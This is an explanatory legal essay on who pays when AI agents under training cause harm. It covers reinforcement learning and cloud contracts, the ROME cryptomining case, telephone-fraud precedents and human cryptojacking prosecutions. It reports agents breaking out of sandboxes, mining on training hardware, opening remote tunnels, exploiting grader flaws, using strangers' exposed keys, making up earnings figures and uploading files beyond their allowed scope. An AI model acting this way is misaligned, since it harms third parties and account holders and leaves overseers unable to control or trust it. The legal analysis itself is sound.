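# Who Is Liable When an AI Agent Under Training Harms Third Parties

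## Agents under training and the ways law assigns loss

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or an account with an online service. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and work through long series of steps without a person approving each one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists research reports, online purchases and software development as typical jobs. Developers train and test agents before customers receive them, often with real tools, because an agent learns little about using a computer without one.

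An agent under training is one that a developer or tester is still training or evaluating. In 2025 and 2026, developers disclosed a series of cases in which such agents did damage. Some used expensive computing for purposes nobody had set. Others broke into their developer's internal systems, or into the computers of organisations that had no part in the work. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss or to answer a criminal charge. Few courts have had to decide who is liable when an agent under training harms a third party, so lawyers reason from older rules about contracts, hackers and careless companies, and one proposal draws on rules about dogs.

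### How an agent learns from reward

Developers teach agents largely by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the cycle used to train ROME, an open-source agent. In the first stage, called the rollout, the model issues an action, such as a command to a computer, the computer returns a result, and the exchange continues for many turns until the task ends. The record of this exchange is called a trajectory. A scoring program then gives the trajectory a single number, the reward. Finally, training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it acts, to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The cycle then repeats with the revised model. ROME's makers used more than a million trajectories, far more than any staff could read.

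Training pushes the model towards whatever behaviour earns the highest average reward, and the reward depends only on what the developer put into it. If the scoring program checks only whether a spreadsheet is correct, then running up a cloud bill, invading a stranger's privacy and breaking the criminal law have no effect on the reward.

Engineers call it reward hacking when an agent earns its score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the agent repeatedly collected the same targets and never finished the course. In a newer example, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the interface that tested its work, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its answer and received a high reward. Over one training run, OpenAI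 measured a rising rate of complex cheating, including searches for hidden files and probing of network settings, and acknowledged that the training had then reinforced it.

Shortcuts of this sort can involve outsiders even when they fall well short of an attack. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched public code repositories for access keys other people had exposed by accident, tried to use throwaway email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it still could not get the data. Using an exposed key may run up charges for its owner. In another of the six incidents, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites so that their partners could fetch it, although their instructions confined them to local files.

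Cutting every agent off from the network would prevent much of this, but some agents need access to do their work. An agent that repairs programs, for example, has to install the libraries those programs depend on, which other people write and host. OpenAI gave its agents a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install packages. It varied network access by task, so some workloads ran without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or downloads. The agents worked in sandboxes, restricted computing environments meant to keep their actions from affecting other systems, and fetched packages through an internal service built on a product from the software firm JFrog. ROME's engineers likewise set network rules for each sandbox.

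Large training runs involve still more parties. *Let It Flow* describes a system that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and cites earlier work in which rollouts made up roughly 70% of the total cost of this kind of training. Few organisations own that much hardware, and many rent it. A training run may therefore depend on a cloud provider, a software vendor, the developers of free packages and the operators of any website an agent can reach, most of whom do not know about the run.

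### Training, evaluation and customer use

In a training run, the developer's software rewards the agent's behaviour and the model changes as a result. In an evaluation run, testers only measure what the model does. Customer use comes later, if at all, since some research models are never meant for release. Outsiders often struggle to tell training from evaluation. When OpenAI published a timeline of its agents' activity in the summer of 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wondered whether "training run" was a mistake for "evaluation run". He concluded from a mention of a reward signal that OpenAI did mean training, and came to suspect that this was central to what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed Australian government websites "during internal training and evaluation", without distinguishing between the two.

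The distinction between training and evaluation could affect what a court finds the developer did wrong. If a scoring program rewarded an agent for misbehaving in training, a claimant could point to the developer's choice of that program and to any earlier episodes in the same run that gave warning. In an evaluation, the complaint is more likely to concern containment and the safeguards that testers deliberately removed. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the filters that stop released models from pursuing high-risk activity, because the filters would have prevented it from measuring the models' full ability. That is a respectable reason, but a claimant's lawyer would still question a witness about the decision.

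Both kinds of run differ more from customer use than from each other. Once an agent is on sale, the developer can argue that the customer is responsible, because the customer accepted terms of service, typed an instruction and perhaps connected the agent to the customer's own accounts. Before release there is no customer. The developer usually writes the tasks, supplies the tools and runs the system, so one company is both developer and operator (whoever is running the agent at the time), and often evaluator too. The victim therefore has fewer possible defendants, but those defendants also have fewer others to blame.

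Some claims are also unavailable because there is no customer. Product liability law, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker, generally requires that somebody has supplied the product. There is also no user who asked for the harmful act, so it is hard to find anyone who intended it. Definitions used in incident reporting differ too. Ezell and colleagues define agent incidents as events involving an agent's "use", whereas the definition they quote from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, extends to "development, use or malfunction", which clearly covers a training accident. But the OECD's list of harms consists of harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment, and a bill for wasted computing does not fit easily into any of these categories.

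### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and appear as a party in court. People and companies have it, but AI systems do not, and they own nothing with which to pay compensation. *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security firm KnowBe4, says an agent "cannot appear in court, hold a legal duty or absorb liability".

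*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them. When an employee breaks into a rival's server, the employee has committed a wrong, and the employer may have to answer for it under vicarious liability, the rule that makes one person liable for another's wrong. When software does the same thing, there is no employee whose wrong a court could attribute to the company.

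Calling software an "agent" doesn't settle how the law treats it. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), by a US law firm, notes that lawyers use the word for someone who acts on another's behalf in a relationship of trust, called a fiduciary relationship. A court could extend the rules for these relationships to software. It could also treat the software as a tool and look only at what the people behind it did, which would require less new law.

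In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who lectures at Harvard Law School, argues that the law on dogs already offers a framework for agents that cause harm. A dog has no legal personality and does things its owner never ordered, yet courts have long had rules for deciding who is liable for the harm it causes. Under the traditional common law of England and the United States, the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), while the keeper of a pet was generally strictly liable only if they knew it was dangerous. Many legislatures have since made dog owners' liability stricter. One could argue that an agent still in training is more like a wild animal than a pet. The analogy does not bind any court, but it shows that the law has dealt with harmful actors without legal personality before.

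The parties who could be liable are known, so The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* goes a little too far in concluding that no one can yet say who is liable. It is still unsettled how much a claimant or prosecutor has to prove against each party, and whether a court would accept the autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because the AI system acted on its own.

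### Contract, computer misuse law and tort

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless some rule moves it to somebody else. Three bodies of law might do so.

Under contract, a claimant must show a binding agreement, a breach of one of its terms and a loss that the breach caused, but usually doesn't have to show carelessness. A cloud provider that wants payment has even less to prove, since the account holder, the person or organisation in whose name the computing is rented, has typically promised to pay for whatever runs under the account. The contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, including claims by outsiders. Contract claims work only between parties who have an agreement, and the owner of a server that an agent happens to find may not have one.

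Computer misuse law applies even without an agreement between the parties. Statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in the United Kingdom make it a crime to access or interfere with computers without authorisation. A prosecutor must generally prove, to the criminal standard, the access, the lack of authorisation and the state of mind the offence requires. Some statutes also let victims sue. Access and lack of authorisation may be easy to prove from logs. State of mind is harder to prove, because the software has none that the law recognises and the engineers may not have known what it was doing at the time.

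The TechRadar piece proposes looking at the organisation instead, and asking whether it understood what the agent could do, could have foreseen that the agent would exceed its authority, and took reasonable steps. These are sensible questions, but they are about carelessness, and proving carelessness is not enough when an offence requires intention or knowledge.

Harm caused by carelessness falls under tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil suits against AI companies to centre on negligence, and each incident reported in the press makes foreseeability easier to prove. An article from LawAI, a legal research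 institute, favours making duty easier to establish too, through clear, plaintiff-friendly categories. It would leave close study of the facts to the later questions of breach and proximate cause (whether the link between carelessness and harm is direct enough to count), so that liability does not spread too far.

Companies have already supplied some of the evidence on breach. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that its incidents happened because it lacked sufficient security controls and its models advanced faster than it had predicted. A claimant would cite the lack of controls, and the defence would cite the unexpected pace of the advances. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a good number of these incidents, which favours the claimant.

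The type of loss may be the harder obstacle in tort. Courts often refuse compensation for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. After an intrusion into its servers, a company may spend a great deal on investigators and new passwords even though every machine still works. Legal systems differ on whether altered data or loss of control over a server counts as property damage, and a negligence claim can fail solely because it does not.

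### Who might pay, and for what

The developer is the most obvious party to pay, because it chose the task, the reward and the safeguards. An outside evaluator may share the bill. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Irregular, a startup, was running the tests in which models from Google and Meta broke into other companies. When an evaluator sets up the environment, its contract with the developer may decide which of them pays. A software vendor may also have to pay if a flaw in its product let the agent out, though vendors' licences usually limit what a customer can recover. Cloud providers also protect themselves by contract, and tend to lose money only when they waive a bill or cannot collect it. An insurer pays if the policy covers the event, and can then often pursue the wrongdoer in its client's place. The victim bears the loss if none of these parties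 pays.

Which area of law applies depends on the harm. When an agent consumes paid resources, the loss is financial, and the cloud contract is the first document to check. The best-known version of this harm is cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computers or paid computing, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. When an agent attacks its own developer's systems, the developer is both the victim and the most likely defendant. It can hardly sue or prosecute itself, which leaves an insurance claim or a dispute with a vendor. Computer misuse law and tort matter most when an agent attacks outside computers, because their owners had no contract with the developer and no chance to refuse the risk. A single incident can involve all of these harms. OpenAI's agents knocked out the company's internal package service days before they reached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share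 AI models and data.

The table lists the incidents roughly by date. Willison dates the first link-posting on the German wiki to 24 May, and Fortune (2026) reports that moderators there began deleting the agents' pages in June. Researchers traced the agents to OpenAI, whose training runs overlapped with these dates, but that does not establish which kind of run produced the edits.

| Incident | Date | Training or evaluation | Who was harmed |
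|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | Reported December 2025 | Training | Whoever paid for the training hardware |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | May to July 2026 | Training from May; evaluation in June and July | Hugging Face, OpenAI itself and a customer of the cloud firm Modal |
| German wiki | May and June 2026 | Not established | The wiki and its moderators |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | "Training and evaluation", according to OpenAI | The Australian government |
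| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Disclosed 30 July 2026 | Evaluation | Three organisations that Anthropic did not name |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model | July 2026 | Evaluation | An outside software project and its maintainer were the targets |

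## ROME: an agent that mined cryptocurrency on training hardware

In December 2025, engineers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on ROME and the software they built to train it. In a passage on safety data, they disclosed that the agent had used some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Axios brought the news to a wide audience three months later in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

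Several digital currencies issue new coins through mining, in which computers compete at repetitive calculations and the currency's network pays the winners. The electricity and processor time often cost the miner more than the coins are worth, unless someone else pays for the machines. Training hardware is well suited to mining because it consists largely of GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations at once.

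ROME was in training when it mined cryptocurrency. No claim, charge, fine or settlement over the episode had become public by December 2026, probably because the corporate group that caused the loss also bore it.

### What the firewall caught

The first sign came early one morning, when the firewall at Alibaba Cloud, the group's computing business, reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like mining. The team met urgently. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the engineers at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a misconfigured firewall rule or a break-in from outside.

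But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The engineers then compared the alert times with their records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs recorded the agent issuing the commands that led to it. None of the prompts contained instructions to do this, and the assigned tasks did not require it.

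Few victims of an intrusion get evidence this good. A log of the commands rules out most of the explanations that a coincidence in time would leave open. Outsiders still have to trust the team's reading of those logs, and accounts differ on how far the mining got. Axios wrote of an agent "attempting" it, whereas the team reported that ROME had diverted GPU capacity. The difference affects the size of the loss, because an attempt that the firewall blocked would have cost almost nothing.

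ROME also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team did not say who controlled that address, but if a person did, the account holder may have someone to sue. The team's own explanation involves no such person. It called the mining and the connection "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, meaning roughly that the agent had acquired resources and access as means to other ends. This remains a hypothesis, because the team did not show that mining ever raised ROME's reward.

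A claimant's lawyer would probably care more about how well the agent was contained than about why it acted. Suspicious traffic reached the cloud provider's firewall despite the network rules on ROME's sandboxes. The rules may have been too loose, or the agent may have found a way past them. Training also continued after the first alert, and the violations recurred. Both facts would matter in a negligence claim. Afterwards, the team built practice tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe conduct for later training.

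The team reported that the mining took computing away from training, raised operating costs and created "clear legal and reputational exposure". It did not say how many GPUs were used, how long the mining lasted or how much money was involved, and it did not name the currency, trace any coins or identify a law that ROME might have broken. Outsiders do not know whether the mining earned anything. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), adds little. Its summary is AI-generated, and its explanation of why the event qualifies opens with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot.

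### The bill under a cloud contract

The engineers were affiliated with Alibaba and the servers ran on Alibaba Cloud, so the provider and customer were probably part of the same group. A bill between them would move money within the group without changing the group's total loss. A developer that rents from an unrelated provider is in a harder position because it will be expected to pay the bill, as the published terms of two large American providers show.

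The customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, makes the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them and whether an employee or an outsider carried them out. The only exception is activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement. Google Cloud's terms similarly make the customer responsible for "any use of its Account". The same wording appeared in its terms of 13 October 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025), two months before the ROME team published.

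Both companies also forbid mining. AWS's ban is in a separate document, the Service Terms of AWS (2026). *Prohibition on cryptocurrency mining*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, confirms that the ban was still in place in early October 2026. The two sets of terms compare as follows.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Forbidden | Forbidden without Google's prior written approval |
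| Suspension | Immediate, on notice, for a security risk, possible fraud or a material breach, among other grounds | Immediate for a breach of the mining ban or suspected access by an outsider, among other grounds |
| Indemnity | Customer covers losses from outsiders' claims about any activity under the account | Customer covers awards and approved settlements in outsiders' lawsuits over its applications or projects, or over forbidden uses |
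| Cap on liability | Twelve months' fees for the services concerned, but with no limit on usage fees or indemnities | Twelve months' fees for the services concerned, but with no limit on usage fees or indemnities |
| Refunds | AWS may choose not to bill charges that build up after a suspension | Credit only, for billing errors that are Google's fault |

Under both contracts, a customer whose agent mines cryptocurrency owes the provider for the computing hours, even though the provider forbids mining, and has also broken the agreement. Not knowing about the mining would be a weak defense to a contract claim. The customer could argue that a company does not "use" a service to mine when its software mines against its wishes. That argument has some force against the ban, which covers what the customer does or allows. It has little force against the bill, because the responsibility clauses cover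 what happens under the account.

Suspension could easily cost more than the mining. A provider may shut down everything a customer runs, including training unrelated to the offending agent, and an AWS customer still owes any charges AWS bills for that period. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a September 2026 revision also toughened Google's remedies, allowing it to end the agreement at once if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a breach can be cured when the mining has already stopped. The computing hours cannot be recovered, but the customer can pay for them and fix the sandbox.

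The indemnity applies only when an outsider makes a claim. ROME's suspicious traffic included apparent attempts to reach internal systems, and a similar agent might get into machines that another customer rents from the same provider. If that customer sued the provider, the provider would seek to recover the cost from the account holder. The AWS clause is the broader of the two, but either would probably cover an agent that a customer trains inside its own project. Neither contract caps this obligation, so an account holder could owe far more under the indemnity than for mining.

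AWS requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so a customer must pay a bill before disputing it. Google does not treat an amount as late if the customer disputed it in good faith before the due date. Both can charge 1.5% interest a month on overdue amounts. Neither promises to refund the cost of unwanted mining, though either could choose to forgive the bill.

A spending limit is a more dependable protection. ConductAtlas also recorded an August 2026 change that introduced such limits for a new type of AWS account. AWS may suspend an account that exceeds its limit and permanently close one that does so repeatedly. For a team training an agent, a limit caps the potential loss but may stop a legitimate run before it finishes.

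### Whether the agent's mining was "unauthorised"

An account holder in this position will want to call the mining unauthorised, as the team itself did. The mining was unauthorised in the everyday sense, because nobody at Alibaba told ROME to do it.

Calling the agent's mining "unauthorised" makes little difference under the contracts. The AWS clause makes the customer responsible whether or not the activity was authorised. Google's terms require the customer to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent and stop "unauthorised use" and to report it promptly, so an account holder who argues that its agent's mining was unauthorised is describing something it had promised to try to prevent.

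The customer has a better argument about who acted. ConductAtlas' *Customer responsible for End User actions* (2026) found another clause, in the August 2026 version of AWS's terms, that treats the customer as having done anything it permits or helps a "person or entity" to do. An AI system is not a legal person, and calling it an entity would be a stretch. "Agents" in the account clause most naturally means people who act for the customer. Still, the customer gains little from winning this point, because the account clause begins with activities and a provider need not show that anyone in particular carried them out.

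The question matters more in practice under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, which offers customers of its paid security service up to $1 million in credits over twelve months to cover the cost of undetected and unauthorised mining on certain rented machines. The programme excludes mining "initiated by the customer", and Google wrote it to address intruders who steal a password and run up somebody else's bill.

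Google and the customer could disagree about whether the customer initiated mining that its own agent started. Google could argue that it did, because the customer installed the agent, gave it access to the machines and started the run. Google could add that the programme repeatedly refers to attacks, and no attacker was involved. The customer could answer that initiating something means starting it on purpose, and that an unclear exclusion in a standard form should be read narrowly. Google has the stronger case, because the whole programme is designed around attacks by an adversary and even requires the customer to help Google's engineers study the attacker's behaviour. But a customer should still ask, because the wording leaves some doubt.

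Even a customer who wins that argument may recover little. The programme covers only ordinary Linux machines on Google's Compute Engine service. It excludes Google's managed system for running software across clusters, which a large training run may well use. The customer must have followed the required security practices and must apply within thirty days of the start of the attack. Most importantly, the credits stop once Google sends a warning. The ROME team received warnings and then saw more violations. Under Google's scheme, a customer in a similar position would pay for everything after the first warning.

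### What the telephone cases add

No court has yet decided who pays when an agent under training runs up its own developer's cloud bill. But courts have dealt with another metered service whose customers received enormous bills for things they never ordered.

In the 1980s and 1990s, many American companies ran private telephone exchanges that let travelling staff call in, enter a code and place long-distance calls at the company's expense. Intruders worked out the codes and did the same. FCC (1996), a document from the US telecommunications regulator, describes how fraud spread from carriers to their customers. Early fraudsters tricked the carriers' own equipment, sometimes with a child's whistle that imitated the switching tones. Customers became victims too as they gained control over how they used the network.

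The leading case is *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Jiffy Lube International, Inc* (1993), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. Intruders had made calls through the remote-access feature of a telephone system belonging to Jiffy Lube, a chain of car-servicing shops, and AT&T sued for the price of the calls. Jiffy Lube had neither made the calls nor known about them, but the court held it liable under AT&T's tariff, the schedule of prices and terms that a carrier filed with the regulator and that bound its customers. One clause of the tariff, quoted in FCC (2001), made customers pay for calls "Originated at the Customer's number(s)". The clause resembles the modern ones about activity under an account. It was still controversial eight years after the ruling, when a customer named GMRI was asking the regulator to declare it unlawful because it left the risk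 of fraud with individual customers.

In *AT & T Corp. v. Community Health Group* (1995), the court looked more closely at what makes someone a customer. Hackers had broken into the telephone exchange of a group of health-care organisations, which argued that they had never ordered the calls. Under the regulator's earlier rulings, a party could order service either openly, by signing up, or "constructively", by failing to take steps to control unauthorised charges to its number. The court found the organisations liable. They had put no protection in place until someone told them about the unusual calls, and AT&T had no duty to prevent the fraud.

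These decisions are unfavorable to the owner of an agent that misbehaves. Jiffy Lube was the victim of an intruder and still had to pay. It is hard to see why a developer whose agent mines coins should not pay too, since the developer chose the agent, designed its training and gave it the machines. The idea of constructive ordering may help a party that took sensible precautions and never signed up for the service. But an account holder did sign up, and it remains a party to the contract whatever precautions it took.

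The comparison has limits. A tariff had a legal force that an ordinary contract lacks, because the carrier and the customer could not simply agree on different terms. Large cloud customers do negotiate, and courts in some countries can refuse to enforce unfair standard terms, though they do so less readily for businesses than for consumers. Cloud providers also know more about what their customers are doing than a telephone company did in 1993. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic typical of mining before ROME's developers noticed it. If a provider sells a customer a detection service and the service fails, the customer has an argument that Jiffy Lube did not.

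At least one telephone customer seems to have won on something like this ground. SecureLogix's *Firm Avoids a Toll Fraud*, a blog post from a telephone security company, describes a firm that refused to pay a fraudulent $35,000 bill from 2011. The court sided with the firm because the provider's security had been inadequate. A vendor's short summary is weak evidence of what a court decided, and the writer called it the first such ruling they could recall seeing in the press. Still, the reported ruling fits the exception in the AWS agreement, under which the customer is not responsible to the extent that AWS's own breach caused the activity. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate" measures to help customers protect their content, but it would be difficult to show that AWS broke this promise when the customer's own agent did the mining.

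Most of these disputes never reached a judge. In a 2001 news story archived by the Information Security News mailing list, AT&T counted 1,400 to 1,500 cases of telephone fraud a year, worth about $15 million in total, or roughly $10,000 each. A company representative said customers usually settled because so many rulings had gone the same way. Disputes over bills from agents under training may also be settled out of court, in which case the absence of public claims is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

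### An invented bill and four account holders

The ROME team gave no figures, so this example is invented. If an agent under training diverted 64 GPUs to mining for 72 hours, it would use 4,608 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost $11,520, which is close to the average loss from a telephone fraud in 2001 and small compared with the cost of a large training run.

If the agent started new machines, the $11,520 appears on the next bill as an extra charge. If it took over machines that the team had already rented for training, which is closer to the ROME team's description, the bill for those 72 hours doesn't change. The team loses the training that the GPUs should have done, and pays again only if it rents another 4,608 GPU-hours to catch up. An account holder disputing the loss can at least point to an extra charge on the bill, whereas lost training time resembles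 the indirect loss that both providers refuse to compensate.

A start-up with an AWS account in its own name owes the $11,520, plus up to $172.80 for each month that it pays late. It can ask for a waiver, but the contract does not entitle it to one. If the start-up has run out of money, AWS becomes one of its creditors and may bear the loss. If the start-up uses Google instead and qualifies for the mining protection programme, and Google warns it six hours after the mining starts, it can recover at most 64 × 6 × $2.50 = $960 in credits. It gets those credits only if Google accepts that it did not initiate the mining, and it must cover the other $10,560 itself.

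A university that owns its cluster receives no metered bill, so the $11,520 is only an estimate of what the same computing would have cost elsewhere. The university pays for some extra electricity, and the rest of the loss falls on the researchers whose jobs waited in the queue for three days. They are unlikely to recover anything. If they work for the university, their department and the one that trained the agent generally belong to the same legal person, which cannot sue itself, so any compensation would come through internal charges. An outside company that had paid for time on the cluster would have a better chance, because it could rely on its own contract. If the university had rented extra machines from a cloud provider to meet demand, it would be the account holder and owe the bill for them, just as the start-up does.

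A laboratory that trains its agent on donated credits faces a further problem, because the AWS terms for promotional credits exclude "any Services for mining for cryptocurrency". If AWS applies the exclusion, the credits do not cover the 4,608 GPU-hours and the laboratory owes $11,520 in cash, which it may not have. The laboratory can argue that it rented the machines for training, and that the agent's later conduct did not turn them into services "for" mining. That reading is reasonable, but AWS can still rely on its separate ban on mining. If AWS never notices the mining, the laboratory loses credits instead of cash, and the donor has unknowingly paid for it.

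The last possible account holder is a contractor that a developer has hired to run the training. If the account is in the contractor's name, the contractor owes the provider, even if the developer caused the problem. The contractor can pass on the cost only if its contract with the developer allows this. A contract that reimburses all computing costs might well cover the $11,520, although the developer could object that mining was not part of the job. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor would normally bear the cost. If the developer holds the account and lets the contractor use it, the developer must pay AWS, because the AWS clause expressly covers activity by a customer's contractors. The developer must then decide whether to try to recover the money from the contractor.

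Fault becomes relevant only in that second dispute. The developer would say the contractor's sandbox was insecure, and the contractor would say nobody had warned it that the model tended to acquire resources. Records like the ROME team's would help settle this, since they show what the agent did, when the alarms went off and whether anyone stopped the run. A contract drafted before *Let It Flow* appeared might not mention such behavior, but parties drafting one since then have less excuse for omitting it.

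## What courts have decided about cryptojacking

Since at least 2013, prosecutors and regulators have pursued people who mined cryptocurrency on computers they had no right to use. They usually have to prove more than a cloud provider does, since a provider can collect its bill without proving that anyone meant to mine. None of the defendants below used an AI agent, and in every case a person wrote or installed the mining software on purpose.

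Of the five main cryptojacking cases, only one produced a ruling on a disputed point of law, in which the Supreme Court of Japan upheld an acquittal. In the others, two defendants pleaded guilty, a company and its programmer settled, and American officials dealt with a researcher without taking him to court.

### Lying to a provider and misusing a login

Charles O. Parks III, who promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert, got computing by lying to the companies that sold it. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes how he opened numerous accounts with two cloud providers in 2021 under various names and company affiliations. He told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students, but neither the company nor the students existed.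 The providers gave him larger computing allowances, and he deflected their questions about odd usage and unpaid balances. In eight months he used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine coins worth nearly $1 million.

Prosecutors charged Parks with wire fraud (fraud carried out through electronic communications), money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. The invented students were good evidence of that intent, as was a YouTube video in which he boasted of writing "a really nice crypto script" in ten days and not working for the rest of the year. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. The office's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* gives the maximum sentence as twenty years in prison. In August 2025 the judge sentenced him to a year and a day and ordered him to forfeit $500,000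 and a Mercedes. The judge postponed deciding how much restitution Parks must pay his victims.

Jonathan Khoo already had a login as a contractor for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so he did not need false names. CSIRO hired him in January 2018 to archive data and support software. He altered data on the agency's servers and supercomputers to make them mine cryptocurrency for him, and earned about A$9,400. Police searched his home in March 2018. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) did not name him, but iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* did.

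Khoo pleaded guilty to unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment, under section 477.2 of Australia's Criminal Code. A person commits that offence only if they know the modification is unauthorised and are at least reckless about whether it will impair a computer or access to data. The court sentenced him to fifteen months' imprisonment but allowed him to serve it in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

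An American researcher with a valid login also mined cryptocurrency on two supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, and was not prosecuted. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) says that staff at one centre noticed an open connection from his account to a site abroad, cut it off and considered whether somebody had taken over the account. The researcher told them that he had started the processes for his research. A second centre then found that he had been mining bitcoin from his home and office in another state, and his own institution found that he had mined Litecoin on its machines. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014), he said he was running tests. Neither university had authorised any tests, and both suspected him of trying to hide what he was doing.

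The inspector general's staff gave two different reasons why no one was prosecuted. In September, the NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) reported too little evidence of criminal intent. In the closing memorandum, investigators instead cited too little evidence of unauthorised access, even though no user of either centre was allowed to mine. A prosecutor would need to overcome both problems, and proof of his intent would not have settled whether a person with a valid login gains unauthorised access by using a computer for a forbidden purpose.

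NSF used its administrative powers, which required no conviction. It suspended the researcher from all federal funding, and its inspector general recommended recovering the costs and debarring him (formally excluding him from such funding) for three years. He eventually agreed to an eighteen-month voluntary exclusion and 100 hours of community service.

### Computing consumed and coins earned

Officials in all three cases put a price on the computing as well as on the coins, and the computing came out far higher.

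| Case | Computing consumed | Value of coins when mined or found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | More than $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | At least 3.5 to 1 |
| Khoo | At least A$76,000 | About A$9,400 | About 8 to 1 |
| NSF researcher | More than $150,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 | At least 15 to 1 |

The gap is unsurprising, since mining often costs more than it earns and these miners did not pay for the computing they used. Scientific supercomputers are also an expensive way to mine. Like these miners, an agent whose reward ignores the cost of computing has little reason to stop when mining loses money.

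If Khoo's ratio held in the invented example of an agent that diverts $11,520 worth of GPU time, the coins would be worth about $1,400. Their actual value would depend on the hardware and the currency, but a developer should not expect them to cover the loss.

Defendants can dispute the higher figure, which is the price a customer would have paid for the computing, because a provider with idle machines may have lost little more than electricity. That argument is weaker where the user signed a contract at the listed price, or where the machine is a supercomputer with a queue. The Australian police said Khoo's mining had taken capacity from work on pulsars, medicine and climate. The same question arises over Parks' unpaid restitution bill, since restitution in American criminal cases is supposed to match the victim's actual loss.

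Forfeiture is based on what the offender gained, not what the victim lost. Parks therefore faces both measures, and which one is larger can change over time. The NSF researcher had mined about 78 bitcoins. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), auctioning them returned almost $820,000 to the agency, more than five times the cost of the computing. If the agency had asked only for the coins' value when investigators found them, it would have received at most $10,000.

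### Mining that a court tolerated

The Japanese case involved much less computing, taken from many people. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning a method of determining whether a program code falls under* (2022) concerns a music website whose operator installed code from a service called Coinhive in September 2017. Whenever someone viewed the site, the code used part of their processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Coinhive kept 30% of the rewards, and the operator was due the other 70%. The site neither told visitors about the mining nor asked for their consent.

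Prosecutors charged the operator with storing a program that gives "unauthorized commands" to other people's computers. They had to show that the program made computers act against their users' intention and that its commands were "unauthorized", which the Supreme Court took to mean socially unacceptable. The trial court acquitted the operator, but the Tokyo High Court imposed a 100,000 yen fine, reasoning that users would not accept a program that used their computers for someone else's profit, even if they noticed no slowdown.

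In January 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the acquittal. It agreed that the mining went against users' intention, because ordinary visitors had no reason to expect it. But it found that the effect on their computers was too slight for them to notice and not much different from that of online advertisements, which people tolerate and which also run without prior consent. The court added that websites need some way to earn money and that mining helps keep a currency's records reliable. *コインハイブ事件と不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪*, a Japanese law journal article on the case by 上野 (Ueno), points out that before the ruling, courts had apparently already fined other people in similar cases through a summary procedure.

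### Removing the decision to mine

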